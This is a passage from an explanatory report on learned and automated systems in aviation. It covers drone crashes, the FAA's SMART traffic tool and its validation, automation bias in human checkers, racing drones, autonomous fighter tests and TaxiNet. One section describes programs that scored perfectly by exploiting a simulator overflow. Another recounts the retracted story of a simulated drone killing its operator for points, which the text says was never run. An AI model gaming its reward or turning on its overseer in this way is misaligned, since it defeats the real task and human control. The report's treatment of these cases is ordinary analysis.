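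The cable strikes are the crashes most likely to have involved a failure of learned vision. If detecting the cable would have made the drone stop or move aside, the missed detection caused the accident. Investigators could attribute the miss to distribution shift only if they had evidence that overhead cables were rare in the training images or that the light or background was unusual, and to brittleness only if the detector did find the cable in a slightly different view.

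The drone may hold some of this evidence. In Huntington Woods, Amazon's crew and the local utility took the drone down from the garage the same evening. If it stored its camera images together with the detector's outputs, investigators can check whether the cable was in view, whether the detector marked the cable as an obstacle, and how the flight software responded. They can also rerun the detector on copies of the images in which the cable is slightly thicker or moved to one side.

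## AI advice in air traffic management and the people who must check it

The FAA now uses a planning tool called SMART across the United States. Unlike a delivery drone, which acts on its own software within seconds, SMART only gives advice, and people decide whether to pass it on. A failure of SMART would therefore involve both a bad recommendation and a person who accepted it.

SMART stands for Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories. According to AP, it combines about 200 data streams in one platform, including weather, flight paths, traffic flow and the number of controllers on duty. It predicts where aircraft will be, compares that with the traffic the air traffic system can handle, and flags where congestion or weather could cause trouble. A team of specialists near Washington studies the results and sends recommendations to the FAA's command centre, which relays them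 to air traffic facilities around the country. Nelson adds in *The FAA Expanded Its AI Air Traffic Tool to All 22 Centers* that each facility's managers can approve or reject a recommendation. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

A traffic forecast can mislead when it is shown without its margin of error. Suppose, for illustration, that a block of airspace can take 40 aircraft an hour and the tool predicts 38. If the tool's errors have a standard deviation of 3 aircraft, the chance that more than 40 arrive is about one in four. A screen that displays only "38, below the limit" doesn't show that risk. The limit is also a forecast, because it falls when a storm arrives or a controller calls in sick.

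The FAA hopes SMART will help most with weather. Its staff now close off stormy airspace in large rectangles, although storms are irregular and often leave gaps that aircraft could fly through. SMART is supposed to help them use those gaps. This could save a lot of time, but a route through a narrow gap depends more on the forecast than a route around the whole rectangle. If the storm drifts ten miles from its predicted position, the gap may have closed, while the wide detour still works. A small forecast error could therefore make this kind of advice fail, even if the forecast is good on average.

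The FAA started using SMART at three Washington-area airports on 21 September 2026 and extended it to the airspace of all 22 en route centres on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, the FAA's 12-year, $875 million contract with the startup Air Space Intelligence covers both SMART and the platform it runs within, which replaces the agency's ageing traffic flow software. News reports often give the full $875 million as the price of SMART alone.

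### What 180 rerouted flights can prove

When the FAA announced the expansion, it credited SMART with helping to find new routes for 180 flights since the September launch. The agency says these routes saved an average of 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel per flight. AP reports that one flight from Tampa to Dallas became 42 minutes shorter.

That adds up to 30 hours of flying time over 50 days, or between three and four rerouted flights a day. The US system handles up to 45,000 flights a day, according to *Air Traffic Control Systems* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. A limited trial should be small, so this is no criticism of SMART, but so few flights give little basis for a national rollout.

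The announced figures also include no comparison group, so the average doesn't show how much difference SMART made. Traffic managers were sending flights around storms before SMART existed, and some of these 180 flights would have received a better route anyway. Other flights may have lost time when the rerouted ones moved into their airspace. And if the FAA counted only the reroutes that turned out well, the average had to be positive.

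A comparison group would not have been hard to arrange. Engineers could have withheld half of the recommendations at random and compared the two sets of flights. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true saving of δ minutes, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 15.7 · σ² / δ²

flights, where σ is the standard deviation of the flights' delays. With σ = 30 minutes (an assumed value) and δ = 10 minutes, n is about 141. So a trial of roughly 280 flights might have been enough to confirm the claimed saving. In practice it would take more, because one storm delays many flights together and they don't count as independent cases.

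The more serious gap for safety is the missing count of bad recommendations. Even if all 180 reroutes had been harmless, the true rate of bad recommendations could still be as high as about 1.7%. This follows from a statistical rule that an event not seen in n independent trials could have a true rate of up to about 3/n, at 95% confidence. If SMART produced 1,000 recommendations a day nationwide, up to about 17 of them could be bad. The number of reroutes that staff rejected also matters, because a high rejection rate would mean either that the tool often errs or that its users don't trust it.

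### A ground stop three days after the expansion

On the afternoon of Friday 13 November, air traffic facilities began to lose radar and communications intermittently, and the FAA halted takeoffs nationwide for about four hours. *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade* (Berger and Rose, 2026) reports nearly 25,000 delayed flights and more than 9,000 cancellations that day. The FAA had switched on SMART across the country three days earlier, and people immediately suspected a connection.

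Officials could not convincingly rebut that suspicion on the first night. Montana Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026) reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed old switches, routers and copper lines, but could not explain why they had become overloaded on an ordinary travel day. Air Space Intelligence denied any link the same evening. On Saturday, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said there was no evidence of any AI-related problem.

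The FAA later said it had ruled SMART out because the platform does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system (Ryan, 2026, *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*). This is a good reason to think that a wrong SMART forecast could not have blacked out a radar screen. By itself, it doesn't quite exclude SMART as a cause, because a program can also strain a network by drawing data from it, and SMART draws on about 200 streams.

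The stronger evidence is the cause that the FAA eventually described. Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) gives Bedford's testimony to a House subcommittee on 1 December:

1. On 21 October a technician from the contractor L3Harris tried to install new communications equipment in El Dorado, Arkansas, and failed.
2. He came back on 13 November. The main fibre-optic line had a fault that he didn't know about, which kept the new router from being configured properly.
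3. He forced the change through.
4. This set off a cascade on the backup copper line, and a flood of signals shut the network down.

The accounts differ over who was to blame, and everyone involved has a stake in the answer. L3Harris said its investigation had found two incompatible types of router, and that a recent copper-to-fibre upgrade had made the problem worse. According to CBS News' *Problems at FAA run far deeper*, Duffy told senators that technicians had misconfigured the router, but accepted that the FAA should have supervised the contractor better. L3Harris would have gained the most from blaming another company's software, yet its explanation also concerned routers. The trouble in El Dorado had also begun 20 days before SMART went nationwide.

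A learned component was in service that day, but on the available evidence its output did not cause the harm, so the ground stop was not an AI failure. It was more like the UK flight-plan failure of 2023, because in both cases the backup failed along with the main system.

The coincidence looks less remarkable given an earlier one. On 21 September, the day SMART began work in Washington, the FAA had to pause flights in the Northeast. Texas Public Radio's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) attributes the outage to a blown circuit in Philadelphia and a backup line that an Amtrak construction crew had accidentally cut. In 2024, GAO found that more than three quarters of the FAA's 138 air traffic control systems were unsustainable or potentially so. When equipment fails this often, some outages will happen around the time a new system launches.

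### The requests for validation evidence

Clearing SMART of causing the ground stop does not show whether its advice is good, which House Democrats had been asking since the launch. Don Beyer, whose Virginia district includes Reagan National Airport, demanded an immediate suspension on the first day. He said he had learned that controllers had neither been consulted on the design nor trained to use the tool, according to Common Dreams' *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'*. *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reports that a conversation with Bedford later eased some of his worries. He still signed a 9 October letter asking the FAA to pause SMART.

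That letter, which the Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (2026) published, contains useful questions for the FAA. It asks which AI models SMART uses, how the agency checked their accuracy, and how they perform in severe weather, with degraded data or during an outage. It also requests the signed safety risk document, if one exists, and asks whether the FAA records which recommendations people accept or override.

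A White House budget office memorandum classes AI in "traffic control systems" as high-impact, so an agency must test it before use, have an independent reviewer check its impact assessment and train its operators. The FAA could argue that a scheduling adviser is not a control system. The lawmakers asked for either proof of the required steps or the written decision that they don't apply.

They also understood that the Washington launch would begin with a 90-day evaluation before any national deployment. An evaluation of that length starting on 21 September would have ended on 20 December, but the FAA expanded SMART on day 50. It may have had enough evidence by then, but the letter asks, among other things, for the criteria it used.

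On 13 October, 23 House Democrats asked GAO to audit SMART and the software around it. They worried, among other things, that SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information". That worry fits language models, which can invent facts, better than it fits SMART, which reportedly uses no generative AI. A forecasting model can instead give a wrong number that looks plausible, such as 30 aircraft when 45 will arrive.

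Twenty-four House Democrats led by Rick Larsen sent a third letter on 24 November. They wrote that they had yet to receive "any substantive information" proving that the FAA had properly validated the system before expanding it. They asked what data the agency had used, what would keep air traffic control running if SMART failed, and whether managers had retaliated against employees who questioned the pace. They wanted answers by 30 November. The FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would respond to the lawmakers directly, according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*.

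The day after that deadline, Representative Hank Johnson said at Bedford's House hearing that the FAA should test and evaluate SMART to make sure it works as intended. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (2026) reports no answer from Bedford. Meanwhile, the administration wants to spend more on such tools. Its latest request to Congress includes $600 million for strategic traffic flow tools, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Prioritizes Network, Cloud, and Automation in $50.1B FAA Request*.

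The lawmakers who signed these letters are all Democrats questioning a Republican administration, and some of their language is heated. The airlines' main trade association welcomed SMART. But the October letter cites airline officials who did not think such tools were ready to transform flight operations immediately, and the lawmakers' request for test results is reasonable regardless of their party.

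Officials have mostly not answered this question in public. Duffy has called SMART essentially "dumb AI" and stressed that controllers stay in charge. FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* quotes his promise at the launch that "it's always going to be a human that manages the airspace in America." Calling the software simple offers little reassurance, because simple software can still make bad forecasts. Human control would be reassuring if people reliably caught the tool's mistakes.

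The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, has not vouched for that. In September it said it had taken no part in designing, testing or implementing SMART and so could not comment on the tool's effect on the workforce. The FAA therefore prepared the launch without the organisation that represents about 14,000 controllers, roughly 3,000 of them trainees, though Nelson rightly points out that this doesn't mean nobody tested the tool.

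### How well people catch wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation although other information contradicts it. With SMART, an omission error would be congestion that nobody notices because the screen is clear, and a commission error would be a bad reroute that everyone approves.

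*Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, reports the classic experiment. They had 80 students perform a simulated flight task that included watching a set of gauges. Some students had a computer aid that announced when a gauge needed attention. The researchers told them the aid was very reliable but not perfect, while the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with about 97% for students without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65% of the time.

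Professionals make these errors as well as students. In a simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues a year earlier, 25 airline pilots missed about 55% of the automation failures that triggered no alarm. Pilots also shut down a healthy engine after a false fire message, even though the other engine instruments showed nothing wrong. Many of them later remembered other signs of fire that had not been present.

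The closest evidence on air traffic controllers comes from Metzger and Parasuraman's *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005), which tested controllers with an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. When the aid was reliable, controllers detected conflicts better and had less mental work. When it missed a conflict, they were worse at finding it than when they worked without the aid. Eye tracking showed that the controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less, which may explain why they missed it.

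Controllers do not always trust machines blindly. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) studied 495 conflict alerts from live operations at US en route centres, of which 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no sign that false alarms had made them ignore true alerts or respond more slowly. Controllers could see the traffic for themselves on radar and had often already moved an aircraft before the alert sounded.

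A controller can check a conflict alert by looking at two dots on a screen, but a specialist who receives a congestion forecast from SMART can't yet see the congestion, and checking 200 streams of data by hand would defeat the purpose of the tool. However, a planner usually has more time than a pilot with a fire warning. None of these experiments tested advice of SMART's kind, so their percentages may not apply to it. Even so, the experiments make it unsafe to assume that a person checking the advice will catch most errors.

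The FAA responds to this with three layers of review, by the specialists, the command centre and the local managers. The value of the layers depends on how independent they are. Suppose each would catch 60% of bad recommendations alone. If they judge independently, 0.4³, or about 6%, get past all three. If the command centre and the local managers assume that the specialists have done the checking, 40% get through. In a 2010 review cited in the October letter, Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. They also found that people become complacent mainly when several tasks compete for their attention. The FAA is thousands of controllers short, and many controllers work mandatory overtime.

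A record of overrides would help to measure how well staff check the tool's advice, but if local managers approve 99% of recommendations, that could mean either that the tool is excellent or that nobody is really checking. A better test is to put recommendations with known errors into simulated shifts and count how many the staff reject. *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool* (Ryan, 2026) reports that lawmakers also want to know who would be accountable for an incident to which a recommendation contributed. Saying that a human decides is a weak answer if that person had no practical way to see that the advice was wrong.

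Skill loss is a slower problem. Cindy Hendrikse, a former air traffic services officer in Johannesburg, surveyed controllers from South Africa, the United States, Canada, Europe, Britain, New Zealand and the United Arab Emirates for a doctorate in aviation law. In a summary on allAfrica, she lists complacency, overreliance and fading manual skills among her main findings. Controllers' workload also increased when automation failed, which is when they would need those skills. Most respondents used unofficial workarounds because their systems did not work together, and she links this to some incidents of reduced separation between aircraft. Respondents said they did not trust AI to do their work, but none knew how their own operations already used it.

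The article gives no sample size or percentages, so we can't tell from it how common these problems are. Most of it concerns automation in general, whether or not it has learned components. She starts from a 69% rise in South African general aviation accidents in 2021–2022 over the previous year, and asks why this happened if technology was meant to improve safety. But the comparison is weak, because the COVID-19 pandemic had kept many aircraft on the ground in the previous year, and more flying would produce more accidents even if nothing else had changed.

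### Forecasts when the traffic changes

The COVID-19 pandemic caused the largest distribution shift air traffic has ever gone through. In April 2020, European airspace had almost 90% fewer flights than in April 2019. The annual total fell from about 11 million flights in 2019 to about 5 million in 2020.

The simplest way to forecast a month's traffic is to repeat the figure for the same month a year earlier. In ordinary years this is usually off by a few percent. For April 2020 it would have predicted roughly eight times as many flights as took place. A machine-learning model with live data should do far better, but how much better depends on its training data.

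Taxi times make a good example. Suppose that at some airport the time from gate to take-off is 10 minutes plus 0.8 minutes for every aircraft ahead in the queue, and that before the pandemic there were usually 15 aircraft ahead at 8 a.m. A departure then took 22 minutes. With only two ahead, it takes 11.6. Compare two models that were equally accurate in 2019:

| Model's input | Prediction in 2019 | Prediction in 2020 | True time in 2020 |
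|---|---|---|---|
| Number of aircraft ahead | 22 minutes | 11.6 minutes | 11.6 minutes |
| Time of day | 22 minutes | 22 minutes | 11.6 minutes |

The pandemic was a covariate shift for the model that counts aircraft, because short queues became common but a short queue still meant the same taxi time. The model that uses the clock faced a concept shift, since the correct taxi time for 8 a.m. changed. No test on 2019 data would have shown which model was fragile. Even the model that counts aircraft could go wrong in 2020, because some airports closed runways and taxiways to store idle aircraft, which changed the routes to the runway.

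Retraining on recent data is the obvious remedy. A model trained only on the past three months adapts quickly but loses the patterns of a busy summer, and one trained on 2020's sparse traffic would have been wrong again when passengers returned. Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, used scenarios instead for its long-range planning. In November 2020 it published three, in which traffic would regain its 2019 level in 2024, 2026 or 2029. In 2024 traffic was still slightly below that level. Scenarios suit planners who must budget for several possible futures, but a tool that recommends a departure time must give a single time.

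This is one reason the lawmakers' question about validation data matters. If the FAA tested SMART on ordinary days, the results would be weak evidence of how it would perform on a day like 14 November, when airlines were trying to move stranded passengers with aircraft and crews in the wrong cities. Staff probably want good advice most on such days, and there are few past examples of them.

SMART can also distort its own training data. If SMART predicts 45 aircraft in airspace that can take 40, and traffic managers respond by moving eight flights elsewhere, only 37 arrive. The forecast then appears wrong by eight aircraft and the warning looks like a false alarm, although it was correct and useful. If engineers retrain the model on the 37, it may learn that this pattern of flights causes no congestion, and fail to warn the next time. To avoid this, they need a record of which recommendations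 people carried out and which they rejected. The October letter asked the FAA about that record.

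## Flight tests of learned and autonomous pilots

A learned pilot's network sends commands to the aircraft many times a second, so people can't check each one first, as traffic managers can check a route from SMART before any aircraft flies it. Engineers have flown such networks on a modified F-16 fighter and on small racing drones. The racing teams have published far more detail about their crashes than the military has.

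### Learning to fly in a simulator

Reinforcement learning trains a learned pilot by trial and error, usually in a simulator. The network, which engineers call a policy, receives the aircraft's estimated position, speed and attitude and returns control commands. The simulator calculates where those commands take the aircraft, and a formula turns the result into a score called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the network to make commands that led to high rewards more likely.

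Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich and Intel, is a well-documented example. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, give its reward at each time step as a sum of four terms:

reward = progress + view + smoothness − crash

The progress term measures how much closer the drone has come to the next gate since the previous step, so a faster drone scores higher. The view term rewards pointing the camera at that gate, and the smoothness term discourages abrupt commands. A drone that hits a gate or the ground loses 5 points, and the attempt ends. Training used 100 simulated drones at once and took 50 minutes for 100 million steps on one workstation.

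A policy trained this way can still fail in the air because of the *sim-to-real gap*, the difference between behaviour in simulation and in flight. The airflow around a fast drone is hard to calculate, and a simulator with too little drag will train a policy for higher speeds than the real drone reaches. Delays also matter, because Swift needs 40 milliseconds to turn a sensor reading into a command, and at 22 metres per second the drone travels almost 0.9 metres in that time. Motion blur also makes the estimated position drift, whereas a simple simulator supplies the exact position.

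Kaufmann and colleagues measured the effect in simulation by comparing Swift with a policy trained under ideal conditions, a policy trained with random variations in physics and sensing, and a conventional controller that follows a precomputed fastest path. All four completed the track under ideal conditions. When the researchers added realistic aerodynamics or sensor noise, Swift still finished, but none of the other three completed a single lap. The conventional controller's failure shows that this sensitivity is not limited to learned pilots.

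Swift coped because its designers had corrected the simulator. They flew the drone around the real track for about 50 seconds while external cameras recorded its true position. They then modelled how the real flight differed from the simulation and trained the policy for another 20 million steps with those differences included. The errors depend on the track, the drone, the sensors and the surroundings, so a new hall could require new measurements.

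Training can also teach a policy to exploit an error in the simulator, because it reinforces anything that scores well. In the late 1990s the software researcher Robert Feldt used simulated evolution, another trial-and-error method, to produce programs that brake a landing aircraft with a cable. Some of them applied a force so large that the simulator could not store the number and recorded it as zero. They earned perfect scores for gentle braking, though the real force would have destroyed the aircraft.

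### The drone that did not attack its operator

A widely repeated story about an AI drone describes a similar loophole, but nobody ran the experiment. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. When its operator kept forbidding strikes, he said, the drone killed the operator.

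News outlets around the world reported this as an actual simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he "mis-spoke". He said he had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military, and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation.

For a real run, the programmers would have had to build an unusual simulator that included the operator as a possible target, removed the veto when the operator died, and attached no penalty to the killing. Loopholes are a real problem, as Feldt's programs show, but a policy can only use actions and effects that its simulator contains.

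### From simulated dogfights to a real F-16

In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which programs from eight teams fought each other in simulated F-16s. The winner, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force pilot 5–0. The simulator gave the program its opponent's exact position, which no real aircraft would have. The program also relied on head-on gun attacks, which Air Force training rules forbid because the aircraft might collide, whereas a collision in the simulator meant only losing a round.

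The move to a real aircraft took less than three years. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), developers uploaded their software in December 2022 to the X-62A, a modified F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base in California, and flew it over several days. The programme's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, said there had been no major issues but some differences from the simulations, which he did not describe.

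The X-62A made 21 flights for the project between December 2022 and September 2023 (DefenseScoop, 2024). The Air Force's own account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), reports that the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during those flights, an average of almost 5,000 lines per flight. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* reports that the AI agents were reprogrammed nearly every day.

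The 21 flights therefore tested more than one version of the agent. Any change could correct one error and introduce another, and the final version may have flown only a few times. Even 21 flawless flights by an unchanged agent would be compatible with a failure rate of one flight in seven.

The X-62A carried two safety pilots, either of whom could switch off the AI. The team started with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose engagements, in which the X-62A and a crewed F-16 came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second apart. A pilot who took over at that moment would have had almost no time to turn away, so the crews' safety depended mainly on keeping that distance.

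Kohler writes that the test pilots never had to use the safety switch "during the dogfights". That covers only the dogfights, and the Air Force has disclosed no failures from any of the programme's flights. Officials also declined to say which side won. A count of pilot takeovers, with the reason for each, would be more useful than the win record, because it would include errors that might have caused a crash if no pilot had been on board.

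### How Swift lost ten races

Swift raced against three human champions on an indoor track with seven gates. It won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper, and set the fastest time. Of its 10 losses, 4 followed a collision with the opponent, 4 followed a collision with a gate, and 2 occurred because it was slower than the opponent.

Swift's collisions with opponents result from its design, not a malfunction. It receives no information about the other drone and was never trained to give way. It flies for the fastest expected time even when it has a clear lead, whereas a human pilot in that position can slow down and avoid risks.

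The gate collisions are harder to classify. Swift has a network that detects gates, conventional software that tracks the drone's motion, and a policy that steers. An error in any of them could send the drone into a gate, and Kaufmann and colleagues do not say which one caused each of the four collisions.

"Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning" names two weaknesses that its races did not measure. Swift's perception system assumes that the track looks as it did during training, and a change in lighting can break that assumption. The paper suggests training in more varied conditions to address this problem, known as covariate shift. Swift also never learned to recover from a crash, whereas human pilots can hit something at full speed and still finish the race if the drone works.

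### Crashes on the way to a title

In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology won a knockout tournament against human champions in Abu Dhabi. It had one camera and no external tracking. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports a top speed of 28 metres per second and a best time of 16.56 seconds for two laps. Even champions often crash at these speeds, and the published results give no finishing time for any of the drone's three human opponents or for the drone itself in the final.

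The team's practice flights are more informative than the tournament. Its policy could demand up to 7 g of thrust, and with vibration and sensor noise on top, the accelerometer reached its limit of 16 g and gave badly wrong readings. A Kalman filter, a conventional program that combines acceleration with camera data, used these readings to estimate the drone's position. An acceleration error of 5 g (an assumed value) that lasts 0.2 seconds shifts the estimate by

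½ · 49 m/s² · (0.2 s)² ≈ 1 metre

The gates were 1.5 metres wide inside, so a drone aiming for the centre would hit the frame.

These crashes resulted from an interaction between components. The learned policy flew manoeuvres that overloaded the sensor, the conventional filter calculated a false position from the bad readings, and the policy then steered by that position. Testing the policy with correct positions would not have revealed the problem.

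To fix the problem, the team replaced the accelerometer reading with a prediction from a model of the drone whenever the two differed too much. One policy had completed 2 of 4 flights before the change and completed all 3 afterwards. That could be luck, since a drone with a 50% success rate completes three flights in a row one time in eight. The corrected filter also tracked the drone's path accurately on the recordings of the crashes, which is better evidence.

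In another fault, the camera cables bent under high thrust and picked up interference from nearby electronics, which corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images across ten recorded flights. The drone completed the course with half its images corrupted, because the gate detector ignored the damaged areas and later checks rejected implausible gate positions. Two of the ten flights ended in crashes. One drone crashed after its camera failed completely. On the other flight, 75% of the images were corrupted, and the drone flew more than 25 metres without a usable image, passing one gate before it hit the next.

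Bahnam and colleagues also compared their simulator's predictions with real flights. They ran each policy 100 times in simulation, varying the drone's physical properties by up to 30%, and all the policies succeeded about 90% of the time. The simulated lap times closely matched the real ones, but the crash rates matched less well because the simulator did not model errors in the vision system accurately. The most reliable policy completed 38 of 43 real flights, while the one that won the time trial completed 5 of 7.

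### Several drones on one track

In Abu Dhabi, the Delft drone also raced against three other autonomous drones. It could not detect them, and it flew into another team's drone as it came up to lap it. By the next championship, in January 2026, the Delft team had improved enough to win the main multi-drone race, according to ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026).

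Khaleej Times' *بذكاء الإنسان وإصراره*, an Arabic-language report from the championship, describes a race in which four autonomous drones started together. Two hit gates almost immediately, a third spiralled off course, and the fourth finished cleanly.

The same event ended with a human pilot, MinChan Kim, beating an AI-piloted drone from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Each had won four races when the drone hit a gate in the ninth and could not recover. A researcher from the institute's team told the newspaper that Kim's advantage was his ability to recover after a crash. She added that lighting not encountered in training can affect the cameras, and that turbulence from a nearby drone can disturb the sensors until the drone loses control. Kaufmann and colleagues had identified lighting and crash recovery as weaknesses more than two years earlier.

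*Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026) shows why several drones are much harder to handle than one. In simulation, copies of a policy trained without other drones flew in four-drone races. The copies all took the same racing line, and the chance of a collision at the first gate was 85%. This is a common-cause failure, because the same policy that works well for one drone led to collisions when several drones used it.

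Training four policies together helped only partly. Policies from the same training run avoided each other almost perfectly because each had learned its own racing line. When the researchers raced copies of one of these policies against each other, average race completion fell to about 60%. The track and drones were the same, so the change in the opponents' behaviour was enough of a distribution shift to cause crashes.

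A policy that had trained against a varied pool of opponents did better, with about 90% completion in simulated four-drone races. Completion fell to 56% with eight drones, more than the policy had trained with. In five real races against Schaepper, who had also raced Swift, the policy finished every time, while he completed an average of 53% of the distance. He was usually behind and took increasing risks to catch up.

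These real races depended on a motion-capture system that gave each drone its own position and the positions and speeds of all the others. They show that a policy can learn to avoid other drones when it is given their positions. Avoiding them is harder for a drone that has to find them with a camera. *On Your Own* (2025), a study of racing without motion capture, still lists reliable position estimates at extreme speeds and the transfer from simulation to flight among the open problems.

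### The loss of a YFQ-42A

On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off from a company airport in the California desert. The YFQ-42A is an uncrewed jet that General Atomics built for the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, in which drones are to fly alongside crewed fighters. The crash destroyed the aircraft, injured nobody, and stopped YFQ-42A flight tests for six weeks.

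General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an "autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) notes that the autopilot is separate from the aircraft's "AI pilot", the software that carries out a mission under a human's direction. The official explanation is therefore an error in conventional automation, not in the AI pilot.

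The company's president, David Alexander, told Aviation Week that the aircraft's autopilot was newly designed for hard manoeuvres and had flown only about 43 times (Trimble, 2026, *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*). The company's standard autopilot has flown almost 700,000 times, but on drones that do not manoeuvre hard.

Trimble describes the new one as a non-linear inversion autopilot. Software of this type starts from the motion the aircraft should make and works backwards through the equations of flight to the control settings. To accelerate upwards at a rate a, an aircraft of mass m needs a lift of m(g + a), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the autopilot uses a wrong mass m′, the aircraft instead accelerates at

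(m′/m)(g + a) − g

If the mass figure is 10% too low and the command is to fly level (a = 0), the aircraft accelerates downward at 0.1 g, or about 1 metre per second squared. Sensor feedback would normally correct some of this. A wrong centre of gravity also upsets the balance between nose and tail, and just after take-off the aircraft has little height in which to recover.

General Atomics has not published the size of the error. It also has not said whether someone entered the wrong figures or the software miscalculated from correct ones. The software fix is consistent with either cause, because it may have corrected a formula or added a check on the figures people enter.

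The company and the Air Force, which both want the programme to succeed, conducted the review jointly and have released only a short summary of the cause. Comparing the crash with the X-62A's 21 flights, which it completed intact, also doesn't show that learned pilots are safer than conventional autopilots, because only the X-62A had safety pilots on board who could take over.

Tests of these aircraft have since become more ambitious. In November, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported that Hivemind, an autonomy program made by Shield AI, had flown several of the aircraft together. In December, a YFQ-42 launched an air-to-air missile from its internal bay, according to *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (Singsit, 2026).

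The Air Force does not always disclose enough to judge such tests. In October the pilot of an F-22 fighter directed a YFQ-44A, Anduril's competing aircraft, in flight. The service did not disclose the manoeuvres or any details of the autonomy software, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*. If the YFQ-44A had made an error, outsiders could not have determined whether a learned component was involved.

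Conventional software has also caused crashes in civil flight tests. In June 2019, an uncrewed air taxi prototype from Aurora Flight Sciences, a Boeing subsidiary, crashed during a test in Virginia. The NTSB found that vibration had disturbed the accelerometers enough for the software to switch to ground mode in flight, which stopped the motors. Five years later, Amazon's MK30 drones crashed in Oregon after a similar error involving a laser sensor instead of accelerometers.

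## Experiments on camera-based taxiing and landing

Researchers test vision networks for taxiing and landing mostly in flight simulators. There they can find out whether the network caused a failure by repeating a run with one condition changed, or by giving the controller the aircraft's true position instead of the network's estimate. The published accounts of the delivery drone crashes include no such test.

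The best-documented example is TaxiNet, an experimental system designed to keep a taxiing aircraft on the runway centreline. Boeing developed it for a DARPA programme. A neural network takes images from a forward-facing camera on the right wing and estimates, for each one, the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its nose and the runway's direction. A controller with handwritten rules turns the two estimates into a steering angle.

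### How TaxiNet steers

Later research groups have studied versions of TaxiNet with the same steering rule. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), the aircraft is a Cessna 208B taxiing at 5 metres per second along a runway at Grant County International Airport in Washington State. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) gives the equations of the control loop. Here, p is the sideways offset in metres, θ is the heading error in degrees, and a hat marks the network's estimates.

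1. The camera takes an image and software shrinks it. The smallest version of the network receives only 8 × 16 grey pixels.
2. The network estimates p̂ and θ̂.
3. The controller sets the steering angle φ = −0.74 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂, in degrees.
4. The aircraft turns at a rate of (v/L) · tan φ, where v is the speed and L = 5 metres is the distance between the front and rear wheels. It moves sideways at v · sin θ.
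5. The camera takes the next image from the new position. In this benchmark, the steering angle changes once a second.

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) defines a perfect network as one whose estimates always equal the true values. Suppose such a network guides an aircraft that is 2 metres off the centreline and pointing parallel to it. The controller sets a steering angle of about 1.5 degrees. One second later, the nose points 1.5 degrees back towards the line, but the aircraft has moved only about 6 centimetres closer. As the controller's heading term grows, it reduces the steering angle and straightens the aircraft before the aircraft reaches the line.

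### Over 4,000 simulated runs

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, searched for conditions that make TaxiNet fail. Boeing first gave its university partners a version of the network without telling them which images it was trained on, so they could not aim their tests at known gaps. They later learned the details, trained their own copy and repeated the experiments. The published figures come from this second round.

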